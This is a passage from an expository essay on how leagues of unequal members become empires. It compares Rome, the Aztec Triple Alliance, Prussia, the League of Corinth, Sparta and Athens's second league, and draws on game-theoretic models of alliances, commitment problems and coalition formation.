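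The coins and the new capital suggest that some of the Italians were fighting for independence rather than citizenship. Rome first offered citizenship to the allies who had stayed loyal. It also tried to put the new citizens into a few voting districts where their votes would count for little, and this changed only after several more years of civil conflict. The Italians' soldiers had not kept them independent, but had given them enough bargaining power to force their way into the ruling state, which no ally of Athens ever did. Athens did give its citizenship to the Samians, but only in 405 BC, when it had almost lost the Peloponnesian War.

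### Tenochtitlan and its partners

Tenochtitlan, the island city whose ruins lie under Mexico City, began as a subordinate ally of Azcapotzalco, the capital of the Tepanec people. Lee's *Reexamining Nezahualcóyotl's Texcoco* describes how the partnership ended. When Azcapotzalco's old ruler died in 1427, his successor killed the king of Tenochtitlan and tried to subjugate the city. The new king, Itzcoatl, needed help. Nezahualcoyotl, an exiled prince of Texcoco living in Tenochtitlan, persuaded two cities to the east, Tlaxcala and Huexotzinco, to fight on its side. The allies defeated Azcapotzalco in 1428.

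Tenochtitlan and Texcoco then took in a third partner, Tlacopan, a city of the defeated Tepanecs. Historians call the result the Triple Alliance, or the Aztec Empire. Its exact founding date is unknown. Battcock (2011), in *La conformación de la última “Triple Alianza” en la Cuenca de México*, collects the dates scholars have proposed. Most fall between 1427 and 1434, although one scholar thinks the alliance became firm only after a later war against the city of Chalco.

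Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan promised to make their conquests together and divide the proceeds. Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a colonial historian descended from the kings of Texcoco, reported that Tenochtitlan and Texcoco each took about two-fifths of the tribute and Tlacopan about one-fifth. Here the tribute came from conquered towns, and none of the three cities paid it to the leader. If income alone determined power, Texcoco should have remained Tenochtitlan's equal.

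Texcoco was probably never Tenochtitlan's equal. Lee points out that Itzcoatl crowned Nezahualcoyotl in Tenochtitlan in 1431. When Nezahualcoyotl moved to Texcoco two years later, he needed officials, priests and craftsmen from Tenochtitlan to rebuild the city. The historian Pedro Carrasco, whose work Battcock summarises, found that Tenochtitlan's ruler directed the armies from the beginning. The kings of Texcoco after Nezahualcoyotl were sons of princesses from Tenochtitlan.

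Even the equal division of tribute may have been less equal than it looks. Ixtlilxochitl wrote that Nezahualcoyotl kept his share in his old palaces in Tenochtitlan, and that the lords of that city used it to reward Nezahualcoyotl's nobles. He gave the flattering explanation that this ensured everyone got what he deserved, but Lee concludes that Nezahualcoyotl did not fully control his own income. Ixtlilxochitl usually exaggerated Texcoco's importance, so his admission that its treasure was kept in Tenochtitlan is more credible than most of his claims. Lee also compared a list of thirteen towns under Texcoco's rule with other records and found that more than half of them were also within Tenochtitlan's sphere.

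Archaeology gives some support to this picture. *El Imperio de la Triple Alianza* (Rojas and Smith 2007) describes a study in which Christopher Garraty traced plain cooking and storage pots through the markets around the lakes. He found that Tenochtitlan strongly dominated the valley's economy.

The best-known act of interference came in 1515, when Texcoco's king Nezahualpilli died without naming an heir. In the usual account, Moctezuma, the ruler of Tenochtitlan, imposed his nephew Cacama, and one of Cacama's brothers, another Ixtlilxochitl, rebelled. If this is true, Tenochtitlan was by then choosing its partner's ruler, which meets Doyle's definition of empire. But Lesbre (2020), in *Linaje de Tlatoque de Tezcoco en tiempo de la conquista*, doubts this account. The story of the imposition and the revolt rests on late accounts, and all the surviving sources date from after the Spanish conquest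 and serve someone's interests. In another late version, Texcoco's council chose Cacama, partly for his prudence. Tenochtitlan's part in installing Nezahualcoyotl in 1431 is better attested, which weakens the case for dating the loss of Texcoco's independence to 1515.

### Was there a Triple Alliance?

Some scholars doubt that the Triple Alliance existed in the form that colonial writers described. After examining the evidence for conquests and tribute, Charles Gibson suggested in 1971 that colonial historians might have invented it. Susan Gillespie went further in a 1998 essay, whose title called the alliance "a postconquest tradition". According to a summary in the library catalogue WorldCat, she argued that people in the colonial period turned a symbolic pattern of organisation in threes into a new historical tradition.

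Battcock rejects this conclusion, but much of what she reports about the sources could support it. Several chronicles in the tradition of Tenochtitlan never record the founding of the alliance. Only Ixtlilxochitl and the friar Juan de Torquemada describe it properly, and both wrote long after the conquest. Only two pictures of it are known, and one is doubtful. The annals of Cuauhtitlan, a smaller city nearby, list Cuauhtitlan as the third ally instead of Tlacopan. In the 1560s, nobles from Texcoco and Tlacopan were asking the Spanish king to return towns that had once belonged to their cities. A tradition that their cities had been two of the three capitals of an empire would have helped them.

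Defenders reply that alliances of three or more cities were common all over Mesoamerica, so the colonial writers did not need to invent the idea. Battcock accepts that historians should reconsider how the alliance worked and what each city did in it, but finds enough in the documents to show that it existed. According to Rojas and Smith, Carrasco thought the three capitals had separate but intermingled territories and were never equally powerful. The strongest evidence may come from the provinces. In what is now the state of Morelos, Druzo Maldonado found some towns with tribute stewards from one of the three capitals, some with stewards from two, and some with stewards from all three. A legend built around the number three is unlikely to have produced such an irregular pattern. Lee, however, later moved closer to Gillespie. The title of his chapter in *Texcoco* (Lee and Brokaw, 2014) presents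 the alliance as a colonial transformation of the earlier political and tributary system.

Whether Gillespie or Carrasco is right, Tenochtitlan is weaker evidence of a league gradually becoming an empire than it first seems. In Gillespie's account there was no three-way league, and in Carrasco's there was one, but Tenochtitlan dominated it from the start. An alliance of equals that slowly fell under its strongest member appears mainly in the Texcocan tradition, whose writers had the most reason to remember their city as an equal. The case is still a good example of a leader ruling through its partners' dynasties.

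The Triple Alliance also shows how quickly such a league could split once a stronger rival arrived. *Late Postclassic Mesoamerican Trade Networks and Imperial Expansion* (Berdan 2017) calls it a hegemonic empire built on existing city-states, which to specialists means one that rules indirectly and leaves local lords in place. Those lords still had followers when Hernán Cortés invaded in 1519. According to Lesbre, during the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521 one king of Texcoco fought on inside the city while his half-brother, whom Cortés had made king instead, sent thousands of warriors to help the Spaniards.

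### Prussia and the German states

Prussia eventually replaced a league that Austria formally led. The German Confederation, founded in 1815, joined about forty states for their common defence, and Austria chaired its assembly, the Federal Diet. Prussia built up a second league around trade, a customs union called the Zollverein. It began on 1 January 1834 with eighteen states and some 23 million people, and left Austria out.

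The customs union divided its revenue by population. This gave many small states more than they could have collected on their own, largely at Prussia's expense, whereas tribute enriched the strongest member. Each member had a veto, and the treaties ran for a fixed number of years, so a state could leave when they expired. But the right to leave helped Prussia most. In 1862 it agreed on a low-tariff treaty with France, and Bavaria and Württemberg objected. Prussia said it would renew the union only with states that accepted the treaty. By 1864 both had given in, because they needed the Prussian market more than Prussia needed theirs.

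Dependence on Prussian trade did not make these states follow Prussia politically. In June 1866 Prussian troops marched into Holstein, a duchy under Austrian administration, and the German Confederation's Diet voted to mobilise against Prussia. Bavaria, Württemberg, Saxony, Hanover and several other members of the customs union fought on Austria's side. They were trying to enforce the Confederation's rules on one of its two strongest members, and they lost in seven weeks. Prussia annexed Hanover, Electoral Hesse, Nassau, Frankfurt, Schleswig and Holstein, and declared the Confederation dissolved.

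Most of the remaining northern states joined the North German Confederation under a constitution of 1867. Prussia took 17 of the 43 votes in the Confederation's Federal Council, the chamber of state governments. These were its own four votes from the old Diet plus those of the states it had just annexed (Hanover's four, Electoral Hesse's three, Holstein's three, Nassau's two and Frankfurt's one). An amendment needed two-thirds of the council, or 29 votes, and the other states had only 26 between them, so Prussia could block any amendment.

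The four southern states joined during the war with France. Archontology's *Germany* records that their representatives and those of the northern confederation approved the agreements at Versailles on 8 December 1870, and that the northern council and parliament accepted the names German Empire and German Emperor within three days. The new constitution of April 1871 was based largely on the one of 1867, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Constitution of the German Empire (April 16, 1871)*.

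Balfour explains in *Second Reich 1871–1918* that the Federal Council now had 58 members and that fourteen votes could block a change to the constitution. Prussia still had seventeen. It had about five-eighths of the empire's area and population, so 29 per cent of the votes was in one sense a modest share. But Prussian territory surrounded twelve of the smaller states. Even at one vote each, those twelve and Prussia had 29 of the 58 votes, and Prussia's vote broke a tie. Prussia could also block changes to the army and navy. The other large states had some protection, since Bavaria's six votes, Saxony's four and Württemberg's four added up to the fourteen needed to block a constitutional change.

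### An empire over its members, or a federal state?

Lawyers generally classify the Germany of 1871 as a federal state, with good reason. *The Constitution of 1871*, an introduction for American readers, describes a federation of 25 states that gave up their sovereignty but kept wide powers over their internal affairs, including everything the constitution did not assign to the centre. Bavaria kept its own railways and post, and its king commanded its army in peacetime. Men throughout the empire elected a common parliament. Prussia could also be outvoted, as in 1877, when it wanted the new supreme court in Berlin but the Federal Council chose Leipzig by 30 votes to 28.

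Prussia kept its hold on the executive despite the federal structure. *Die Reichsverfassung von 1871*, a set of lecture notes from Universität Leipzig, points to the overlap of offices. The Prussian king was emperor, and the chancellor normally served as Prussia's prime minister while also chairing the Federal Council. If a state failed in its duties, the council could order the other states to compel it, and the emperor carried out the order. This might have worked against Saxony, but it's hard to imagine the emperor sending troops against his own kingdom.

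Doyle's term "empire" fits Hanover but does not really fit Bavaria. Prussia conquered Hanover, deposed its king and governed it as a province. Bavaria lost its foreign policy and the right to leave, but it negotiated special terms, and its people gained votes in the institutions that bound them. Bavarians had joined a state in which Prussia was by far the strongest member, and in that respect they were closer to the Italians after 87 BC than to the Samians under Athens.

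### The League of Corinth, which a conqueror founded

Some leagues are under one power's control from the start. Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens and Thebes at Chaeronea in 338 BC, stationed garrisons at several strategic points in Greece, and only then organised the Greek states, apart from Sparta, into what historians call the League of Corinth. On paper, its members had better guarantees than any ally of Athens. They had a common council and judges, freedom of navigation, and a promise that nobody would attack them or interfere in their internal affairs.

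The members also swore not to overthrow the kingship of Philip and his descendants, or any constitution in force when they took the oath. Since Philip had just helped his friends into power in some cities, the oath protected those governments too. The council elected him to command a war against Persia. When Thebes revolted in 335 BC, Philip's son Alexander captured it and left its punishment to his Greek allies, some of them old enemies of Thebes, who voted to destroy the city.

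The League of Corinth was a tool of a power that had already won, so it did not change from an alliance into an empire. The same is true of the Warsaw Pact, which the Soviet Union founded in 1955 with communist states it already dominated. Counting such leagues among those that became empires would make this change look more common than it is. They are more useful as a warning that charters can mislead. A historian who had only the League of Corinth's oath and list of guarantees might think it was a freer association than the Delian League of 478 BC.

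### The routes compared

The answers to the five questions are quite different on force. The Italians, Texcocans and Bavarians all kept their own fighting men. The answers about leaving are much more alike. In the German case, a state could leave only the customs union, and Prussia was the member that stood to lose least by leaving.

| Question | Rome and its allies | Triple Alliance | Prussia and the German states | League of Corinth |
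|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the means of force? | Allies keep their soldiers, under Roman command | Each city has warriors; Tenochtitlan directs the armies | Mostly Prussia; Bavaria keeps its army in peacetime | Macedon, with garrisons in Greece |
| Who sets contributions and judges disputes? | Rome, after 338 BC | Fixed shares of tribute, with Texcoco's stored in Tenochtitlan | Federal Council and elected parliament from 1871 | A common council, under Macedonian leadership |
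| Do the rules bind the leader? | Hardly, after 338 BC | Probably not | On ordinary laws; Prussia can block amendments | Not in practice |
| Can a member leave? | No; Rome reconquered those that joined Hannibal | Part of Texcoco does, with Spanish help | From the customs union at expiry; not from the empire | No; Thebes tries in 335 BC |
| Is there a rival to turn to? | Samnites, later Hannibal | Tlaxcala, later the Spaniards | Austria until 1866, France until 1870 | Persia, until Alexander conquers it |

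## Why power gathers in the strongest member

Athens, Rome and Prussia came to control their allies in different ways and at very different speeds, but economists and political scientists have described several pressures that affect any league of unequal members. Much of this work uses simple mathematical models in which every member acts rationally in its own interest. If the models are right, a league can become an empire without anyone planning it.

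### How paying more leads to command

A fleet that keeps the Persians out of the Aegean protects an island that sent no ships just as much as one that sent ten. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) therefore treats an alliance's defence as a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they have contributed. One member can usually enjoy such a good without leaving less for the others. A member that benefits without contributing is free riding.

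They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for their forces. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so alone it might want 100 warships where Little Atlantis would want 20 (the numbers are only an illustration). If both still built that many as allies, each would have the protection of 120 ships, more than either thinks worth the money. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total is 100. Little Atlantis, which wanted only 20, then has no reason to build any. If it spends some of what it saves on extra defence, it contributes something, but still less than its share.

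Such alliances also end up with too few ships. Suppose a ship costs 10 and is worth 9 to the leader and 3 to each of four allies. Together the members value it at 21, but none will build it alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 1964 figures for fourteen members of NATO. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Larger economies generally spent larger shares, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. That is a moderate correlation from a small sample. Portugal was an exception, with almost the smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7 per cent, but it was also using its forces against an independence movement in Angola, a purpose its allies didn't share.

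Their evidence from NATO's common pipelines and supply depots is more persuasive. The members had agreed to pay fixed percentages of the cost, so none could leave the others to pay for the next pipeline. Smaller economies tended to pay larger shares of their income, with a correlation of −0.54 between the size of the economy and the share paid. The agreement may not fully explain this, because most of the facilities were in the smaller countries, which earned money from the construction and eventually owned them.

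So far the theory describes a leader that pays too much, but not how that leader comes to rule an empire. Olson and Zeckhauser even thought that small allies usually had the advantage in bargaining. If the leader threatened to stop defending the alliance, carrying out the threat would hurt the leader most, and successfully pressuring a small ally would gain it only a few ships.

In a footnote, Olson and Zeckhauser describe how a member that carries more of an alliance's burden can come to command it. Some members may supply extra forces in return for more influence over the alliance's policy, while others give up influence in order to contribute less. Those that gain influence then value the alliance more and contribute more, while the others value it less, contribute less, and have less to bargain with the next time. Olson and Zeckhauser reported a similar worry about the United Nations,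 where smaller countries often failed to pay their quotas and the American share rose to a degree that threatened the organisation's independence.

Warships can also be turned on allies. The fleet that Athens kept up against Persia was equally good for besieging Thasos.

Free riding should be weakest when the danger is greatest. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States added more and more strength to the Allied side. Allies should slacken once the enemy seems beaten, but this fits the Aegean only roughly, because Thucydides places his remarks on allies who avoided service before his account of the victory at the Eurymedon. Distrust also reduces free riding, because a country that fears its allies has its own reason to stay armed. For a small ally, fear of the leader may be the best reason to keep a navy. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd but logical conclusion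 that the United States should not hope for too much unity among its allies, since it might prove very expensive.

### Why each ally gives up its ships

The allies of Athens paid tribute, so they were not exactly free riders. But an ally that paid instead of supplying ships kept all of the savings, while every ally shared the danger of a stronger Athens.

Imagine a leader with 100 ships and ten allies with 10 each. When an ally pays the leader instead of supplying its ships, the leader uses the money to man 10 more ships of its own. Suppose also that there is a 60 per cent chance that the leader will some day try to subdue its allies, and that they would resist together. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) uses a standard formula in which each side's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of the total force.

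| Allies that have commuted | Ships (leader : allies) | Leader's chance of winning | Allies' chance of subjection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 : 100 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 110 : 90 | 55% | 33% |
| 5 | 150 : 50 | 75% | 45% |
| 10 | 200 : 0 | 100% | 60% |

Suppose each of ten allies can commute its military service, paying money instead of sending forces. Commuting saves an ally 1 a year, but each commutation raises every ally's chance of subjection by 3 percentage points. If an ally would lose 20 a year under subjection, the added risk is an expected loss of 0.6 a year for each ally, or 6 for all ten together. The ally that commutes still gains 0.4 a year, whatever the others do, so all ten commute. Each ally then saves 1 a year, but its chance of subjection has risen by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 6 a year.

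This is a collective-action problem, in which each ally's best choice leaves all the allies worse off. A pact to keep their ships would make every ally better off by 5 a year, but each would do better still by breaking the pact while the others kept it. The leader would normally punish those who break agreements, but it gains from every breach of this one.

Larger allies have a stronger reason to keep their ships. If four of the allies were replaced by a single one with 40 ships and four times as much to lose, it would save 4 a year by commuting, but it would add 12 percentage points to its own risk of losing 80, an expected loss of 9.6. On these assumptions, any ally with more than about 17 ships does better to keep them. This may help explain why Samos, Chios and Lesbos kept their fleets after most of the others had given theirs up, though they were also rich enough to afford the crews.

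The example favours the allies by assuming that they would fight together. An ally with 10 ships that expects to face the leader's 100 alone has about a 9 per cent chance of winning, so it loses very little protection by giving up its ships. When Samos revolted in 440 BC, Chios and Lesbos sent ships to help Athens, and smaller allies can hardly have expected more support than Samos received. Skill matters as well as numbers. Skaperdas and Vaidya's fuller formula gives one side an edge for better technology or a favourable position, and Athenian crews that rowed every summer would have had a similar edge over allied crews that had stopped practising.

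Members may also have good reasons to hand over some of their forces. *The Optimal Degree of Centralization* (Zheng 2016) models two regions that can plunder each other and a centre that helps whichever one is attacked. If one region produces 1, the other produces 3, and each has half the power, the poorer region has an even chance of seizing the combined 4. It would get 2 on average by attacking, twice what it has. If each region hands half of its power to the centre, the poorer region's chance falls to a quarter. It would then get 1 on average, so it would gain nothing by attacking.

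An island that gave Athens its ships in return for safety from pirates and neighbours was making this kind of exchange. However, Zheng's main results assume a neutral, trustworthy centre. When he makes the centre greedy, the outcome depends heavily on whether it can commit to a tax rate in advance. If it can, a moderate rate serves it best.

### Why a growing leader cannot bind itself

Leaders of leagues have made many promises about how they would treat their allies. These promises are hard to rely on because a leader may change after making them, and its allies will still have to live with it.

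War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asked why states still fail to agree on one. One of his answers was that a state whose power is growing cannot commit itself to moderation later. It might sincerely offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it can get better ones, and nobody can hold it to the old bargain. The weakening side may therefore attack while it still has a chance, even if neither side is aggressive or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's account, the weakening side fears the peace it will later have to accept more than it fears a future attack.

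Powell (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left to divide after each side has received what it could get by fighting.

Suppose a league's leader and its allies are evenly matched, and that a war between them would destroy a fifth of what they are disputing. By fighting now, the allies can expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original total. If they wait, and the leader's chance of victory rises to 70 per cent, it could get 56 per cent by fighting. The allies can buy it off with that much and keep 44, so waiting is better than war. If the leader's chance rises to 80 per cent, they must give up 64 and can keep only 36, so they do better to fight at once. The dividing line is a rise of 25 percentage points. (The calculation assumes that both sides care about the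 long run, so that the last good year before the shift counts for little.)

Ships complicate this because giving them up itself changes the balance of power. Fearon (1996) dealt with concessions of this kind in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, and Powell explains the result. If small concessions bring only small changes in power, the stronger side keeps asking for just enough to leave the weaker one indifferent between yielding and fighting. The weaker side yields each time, and there is never a war. Only a sudden jump in power makes fighting worthwhile, and if war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump has to be more than the same 25 points.

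In the example of the ten allies, each commutation raises the leader's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points. Six allies commuting at once would raise it by 30 points, enough to justify a revolt if the allies could see it coming. If the same six commute one after another, no single commutation justifies a war. Allies who mean to resist should therefore do so early, because each later demand will also be too small to fight over, and their odds will be worse.

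Finland faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when Stalin asked for tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused largely because they couldn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides had wanted to avoid it. Most of the allies of Athens instead gave way a little at a time.

Powell adds that a state may prefer war to paying for deterrence forever. He quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Allies who want to counterbalance their leader must likewise pay for their fleets every year, even when the leader behaves well.

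Fearon points out that a rising state can in principle avoid this problem by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, and may even want to if this prevents an attack. European powers sometimes did something similar when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. By this logic, Athens could have reassured its allies by paying for ships in their harbours, but it had little reason to do so once it no longer feared them. Otherwise, the allies would have needed an outside guarantor to make Athens's promises credible. Some people now hope AI could play that role.

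### When the weak can shut out the strong

The allies in these examples either stay together or fall separately, but they might also combine against the leader before it becomes too strong. Garfinkel (2002) criticises the tradition that began with Olson and Zeckhauser for taking an alliance's membership as given. Her model assumes neither fixed membership nor peace among the members. People join forces to win a resource such as territory, and must then keep the peace among themselves while they use it.

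Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) models which groups can hold together when nobody can make a binding promise. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can throw out the rest, who lose everything and never return. Those who remain divide the prize in proportion to their power, so everyone would like to belong to a small group, but nobody wants to join one that will throw them out next.

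If an alliance has two members, with powers 3 and 4, the stronger removes the weaker. Three members with powers 3, 4 and 5 are safe. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because the stronger would then remove it. If the powers were 2, 3 and 6, the strongest would have more than half of the total power and would rule alone.

If a fourth member with power 10 joins the group of 3, 4 and 5, the others expel it, even though it is at least twice as strong as any of them. Together they have 12, more than half of the total of 22, and they already know that they are safe with one another. The strongest member might try to break them up by offering a partnership to the members with 4 and 5, but they would turn it down because its 10 would outweigh their combined 9 and it could then throw them both out. With a power of 13 it would have ruled everyone, but at 10 it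 still needs partners and is strong enough to frighten them.

*Too Big to Prevail* (2021), a working paper on coalition experiments, supports part of this. In standard coalition games, players agree on how to split the prize when they form their group. In practice, they often settle the split afterwards, when a strong partner can demand a new one. The paper predicted that a player could then suffer from being too strong, and its experiments confirmed this. The players were volunteers, however, not governments.

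In 1428, for example, Tenochtitlan and several other cities combined to defeat Azcapotzalco, which had been stronger than any of them. Tenochtitlan later dominated its own partners, which is also possible in the model because it doesn't include loyalty between allies.

In the league where the leader has 100 ships and ten allies have 10 each, the leader has exactly half of the power, so under these rules it cannot expel the others alone. It needs at least one ally's help, but a group of nine or fewer helpers would be weaker than the leader once the rest had gone. No ally should therefore agree to help, and the whole league survives. A single commutation would give the leader 110 of the 200 ships, enough to rule everyone, so a balance that looks solid may depend on one member's decision.

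If the leader had only 95 ships, the ten allies together would be strong enough to expel it, but in the model they still don't. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that when members are nearly equal, only groups of certain sizes, such as 3, 7 and 15, are safe from their own members. Without the leader, the seven weakest allies could turn on the three strongest, so those three have an interest in keeping the leader. One shouldn't read too much into the number, but this may be one reason medium-sized members sometimes side with a leader they fear.

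The model's assumptions suit a junta better than a league. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, includes palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's support among the dangers such regimes face. A general who loses a coup may well lose everything, while a city that loses a war often survives and can revolt again. The power of expelled members also disappears in the model, whereas Athens took over the ships and revenues of the allies it defeated, which made each further conquest easier.

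### What the models leave out

A rival outside the league can make the strongest member harder to expel. The members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can expel the one with 10 if they don't need its help against anyone else. But if they face an enemy of power 15, their combined 12 is not enough, and they may have to put up with the strong member. The allies who rejected Sparta's command in 478 BC could do so because Athens was ready to lead them against Persia.

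The argument for revolting early or never also assumes that the leader keeps growing. Many of the cities that left Athens in 412 BC had been without navies for decades. They revolted late, once Athens was weaker and Sparta could reach them by sea. The cities of Thrace had not needed to wait so long because a Spartan army could reach them.

Counting forces also fails to explain why Rome kept most of its allies in central Italy. Together, Rome's allies outnumbered it, and Hannibal's invasion gave them an excellent opportunity to leave, yet most of those in central Italy stayed loyal. Rome's separate treaties with each ally made it hard for them to act together, but some probably also thought Rome a better master than Carthage, or felt an attachment to it that such calculations leave out.

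Allies also have internal factions. Powell shows that a faction in power may take its country into a damaging war if victory would help it keep office. The same reasoning suggests that a faction may welcome foreign control. A democrat in Samos who owed his position to Athens might have lost more from his city's independence than from its subjection. A single estimate of an ally's loss from subjection leaves out such conflicts of interest within the city.

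The coalition models mostly leave out trade, although Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that economists should study trade and security together. Prussia was by far the largest member of the German customs union from the beginning. Under the coalition model, it should have taken everything as soon as it could, but for about thirty years it gave the smaller states more than their share of the revenue to keep them in the union.

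## Leagues that did not become empires

Sparta led an alliance from the mid-sixth century BC to 404 BC without taking regular tribute from its allies or making them give up their armies. If the pressures that turned Athens into an imperial power affect every unequal league, something must have held Sparta back. Other leagues had different restraints. Athens gave the members of its second league written promises, two rival Chinese powers led a pact together, and no Achaean city was strong enough to rule the others.

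### Sparta and its allies

Historians call Sparta's alliance the Peloponnesian League, after the southern peninsula of Greece where most of its members lived. Sparta had already conquered its neighbours in Messenia and made them helots, and it tried to do the same to Tegea, a city on its northern border, but failed. Herodotus says the Spartans brought fetters for their prisoners and ended up wearing them. The league began around 550 BC, when Sparta settled for an alliance with Tegea instead. Most other cities of the Peloponnese then made similar treaties, several because they feared Argos, Sparta's main rival in the region.

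Each ally swore to have the same friends and enemies as the Spartans and to follow wherever they led. The allies had no treaty with one another and sometimes fought each other. By Nexon and Wright's test this looks like the start of an empire, because each member was tied to the centre but not to the other members. But the allies gained more say over time. In about 506 BC the Spartan king Cleomenes called out their armies without telling them that he meant to put a friend in power at Athens. The Corinthians went home when they found out, Sparta's other king also opposed the plan, and the expedition collapsed. When Sparta wanted to restore a former tyrant of Athens a year or two later, it consulted the allies first, and they followed Corinth in refusing.

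Historians usually trace the league's congress to these quarrels. The Spartan assembly debated a war first, and if it was in favour, the allies met and voted. Each ally had one vote, whatever its size, and the majority's decision bound the rest. The congress could block a war that Sparta wanted but not start one that Sparta opposed. When Samos revolted against Athens in 440 BC, the allies voted against going to war, which left the Samians without the league's help. The Corinthians later took credit for the decision. In 432 BC the congress voted to fight Athens, after Corinth had hinted that it might otherwise look for another alliance.

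Sparta commanded in war, and its officers decided how many soldiers each city should send. The treaties were permanent, so members that wanted to leave usually claimed that Sparta had broken its treaty with them. They could also plead a conflicting duty to gods or heroes, which the notoriously devout Spartans found hard to reject. In 421 BC Corinth refused to join a peace with Athens because it had already sworn oaths to some allies in Thrace. In 394 the small city of Phlius gave a sacred truce as its excuse for missing a battle.

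Sparta probably went no further mainly because its allies had their own armies. Most of their soldiers were hoplites, heavy infantrymen who were often farmers and owned their armour. Such an army cost a city far less to keep between wars than a fleet did, so Sparta's allies had less reason than those of Athens to pay someone else to fight. They also supplied much of the league's strength. The Athenian writer Xenophon reports that about 6,000 hoplites from Sparta's own territory and at least 7,500 from its allies fought in a battle near Corinth in 394 BC, and he seems to leave out several contingents.

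Sparta also needed these allies at home. Herodotus put the number of Spartan citizens at about 8,000 in 480 BC, and Aristotle wrote that it later fell below 1,000. The citizens lived among a much larger population of helots, their subjugated labourers, and Sparta's treaties obliged the allies to help if the helots revolted. Because Sparta relied on this help, it could not easily treat its allies as subjects.

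But Rome also relied on its allies' soldiers, and it still came to rule Italy. One difference is that Rome turned many of the people it defeated into citizens and so kept growing, while Sparta hardly ever admitted outsiders. Another is that Sparta's allies included Corinth, a rich city with its own fleet, which could refuse an order and expect other allies to refuse too. After 338 BC, none of Rome's Latin allies was in that position.

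The friendly oligarchies in the allied cities were a cheaper means of control than garrisons. The rich men who ran them counted on Spartan help against their poorer fellow citizens, and some sent their sons to be educated in Sparta. Their dependence gave Sparta much of the obedience that Athens got from officials and settlers. The men who cast the allies' votes in the congress often owed their positions to Sparta, but they still sometimes voted against it, so the congress was more than a formality.

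### What changed in 404

Sparta became much harsher after it defeated Athens. Its admiral Lysander put boards of ten men in charge of many former Athenian allies, often with a Spartan governor and a garrison. The historian Diodorus, writing in the first century BC, says that Sparta collected more than 1,000 talents a year from them. In about 400 BC Sparta also punished Elis, which had left the Peloponnesian League twenty years earlier. It forced Elis to rejoin and freed the smaller towns that Elis controlled.

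Corinth and Thebes turned against Sparta and went to war with it in 395, with Athenian help and Persian money. The war ended in 387/6 with the King's Peace, in which the Persian king declared that the cities of Greece should be autonomous. Sparta made itself the enforcer of this principle and soon abused that role. In 385 it broke up the city of Mantinea, an old ally, into villages. Three years later a Spartan officer seized the citadel of Thebes in peacetime, and Sparta kept it.

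About the same time, Sparta let its allies pay instead of sending men. The daily rate was three obols (half a drachma) for a hoplite, in the heavy coinage of Aegina, and four times as much for a cavalryman. Many cities liked the arrangement, and Sparta could hire mercenaries with the money. The same exchange, known as commutation, had disarmed the allies of Athens, but here it had little time to take effect. In 371 BC the Thebans destroyed a Spartan army at Leuctra, and soon afterwards they freed the Messenians. Elis, Mantinea and Tegea left the league. In 366 Corinth asked for and received Sparta's permission to make a separate peace, and the league was effectively over.

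The treaties did not change in 404, and the congress still met. The biggest change was that Athens had lost its fleet and walls, so an ally that quarrelled with Sparta had no strong protector nearby. The allies' votes and soldiers had protected them better while Sparta had a rival.

### The charter of Athens's second league

Athens got a chance to lead again in 378 BC, when a Spartan governor tried to seize its harbour by night and a Spartan court acquitted him. The Athenians combined their existing alliances with Chios, Byzantium, Thebes and others into a league, and invited more states to join. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC* translates the terms, which a citizen named Aristoteles proposed to the assembly.

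The decree begins by stating its purpose, which was to make the Spartans leave the Greeks free, autonomous and at peace, with secure possession of their land. A further clause endorsed the peace with the Persian king, but somebody later chiselled it off the stone, perhaps after relations with Persia had worsened. Membership was open to Greeks and non-Greeks on the European mainland and to islanders who were not the king's subjects. This excluded the Greek cities of Asia Minor, which the King's Peace had given to Persia, so Athens could recruit allies without provoking the king.

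Each member was to be free and choose its own constitution. It would not have to accept a garrison or a governor, or pay *phoros*, the old word for tribute. New members would get the same terms that Chios and Thebes already had. Each term ruled out something Athens had done to earlier allies such as Erythrae and Samos.

Under the clauses on land, Athens gave up whatever its citizens or its treasury owned in the territory of any state that joined. From that year no Athenian could acquire a house or land there by purchase, as security for a loan or in any other way. Any ally could report a violation to the allies' representatives, who would sell the property, give half the money to the informer and keep the other half for the allies in common. Athenian courts had judged the allies in the first league, but in this one the allies could confiscate an Athenian's property and had a financial reason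 to look for violations.

Athens also promised to demolish any inscriptions in the city that were unfavourable to a new member. If anyone attacked a member, the Athenians and the allies would come to its aid by land and sea with all their strength. Anyone who proposed to annul any part of the decree would lose his civic rights and his property, and the Athenians and the allies would try him for breaking up the alliance. The penalty was death or exile, and a man condemned to death could not be buried in Attica or in allied territory.

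The decree mentions the allies' representatives without explaining how they worked. Other sources show that they formed a council in Athens, with one vote for each ally and no Athenian member. League business went through both this council and the Athenian assembly. The arrangement resembled Sparta's congress, but the council's veto was weaker because the assembly could act without the council's agreement when it cared enough. In 346 BC, when Athens was making peace with Philip of Macedon, the allies proposed that any Greek state should have three months to join the treaty. The Athenians made peace without this provision.

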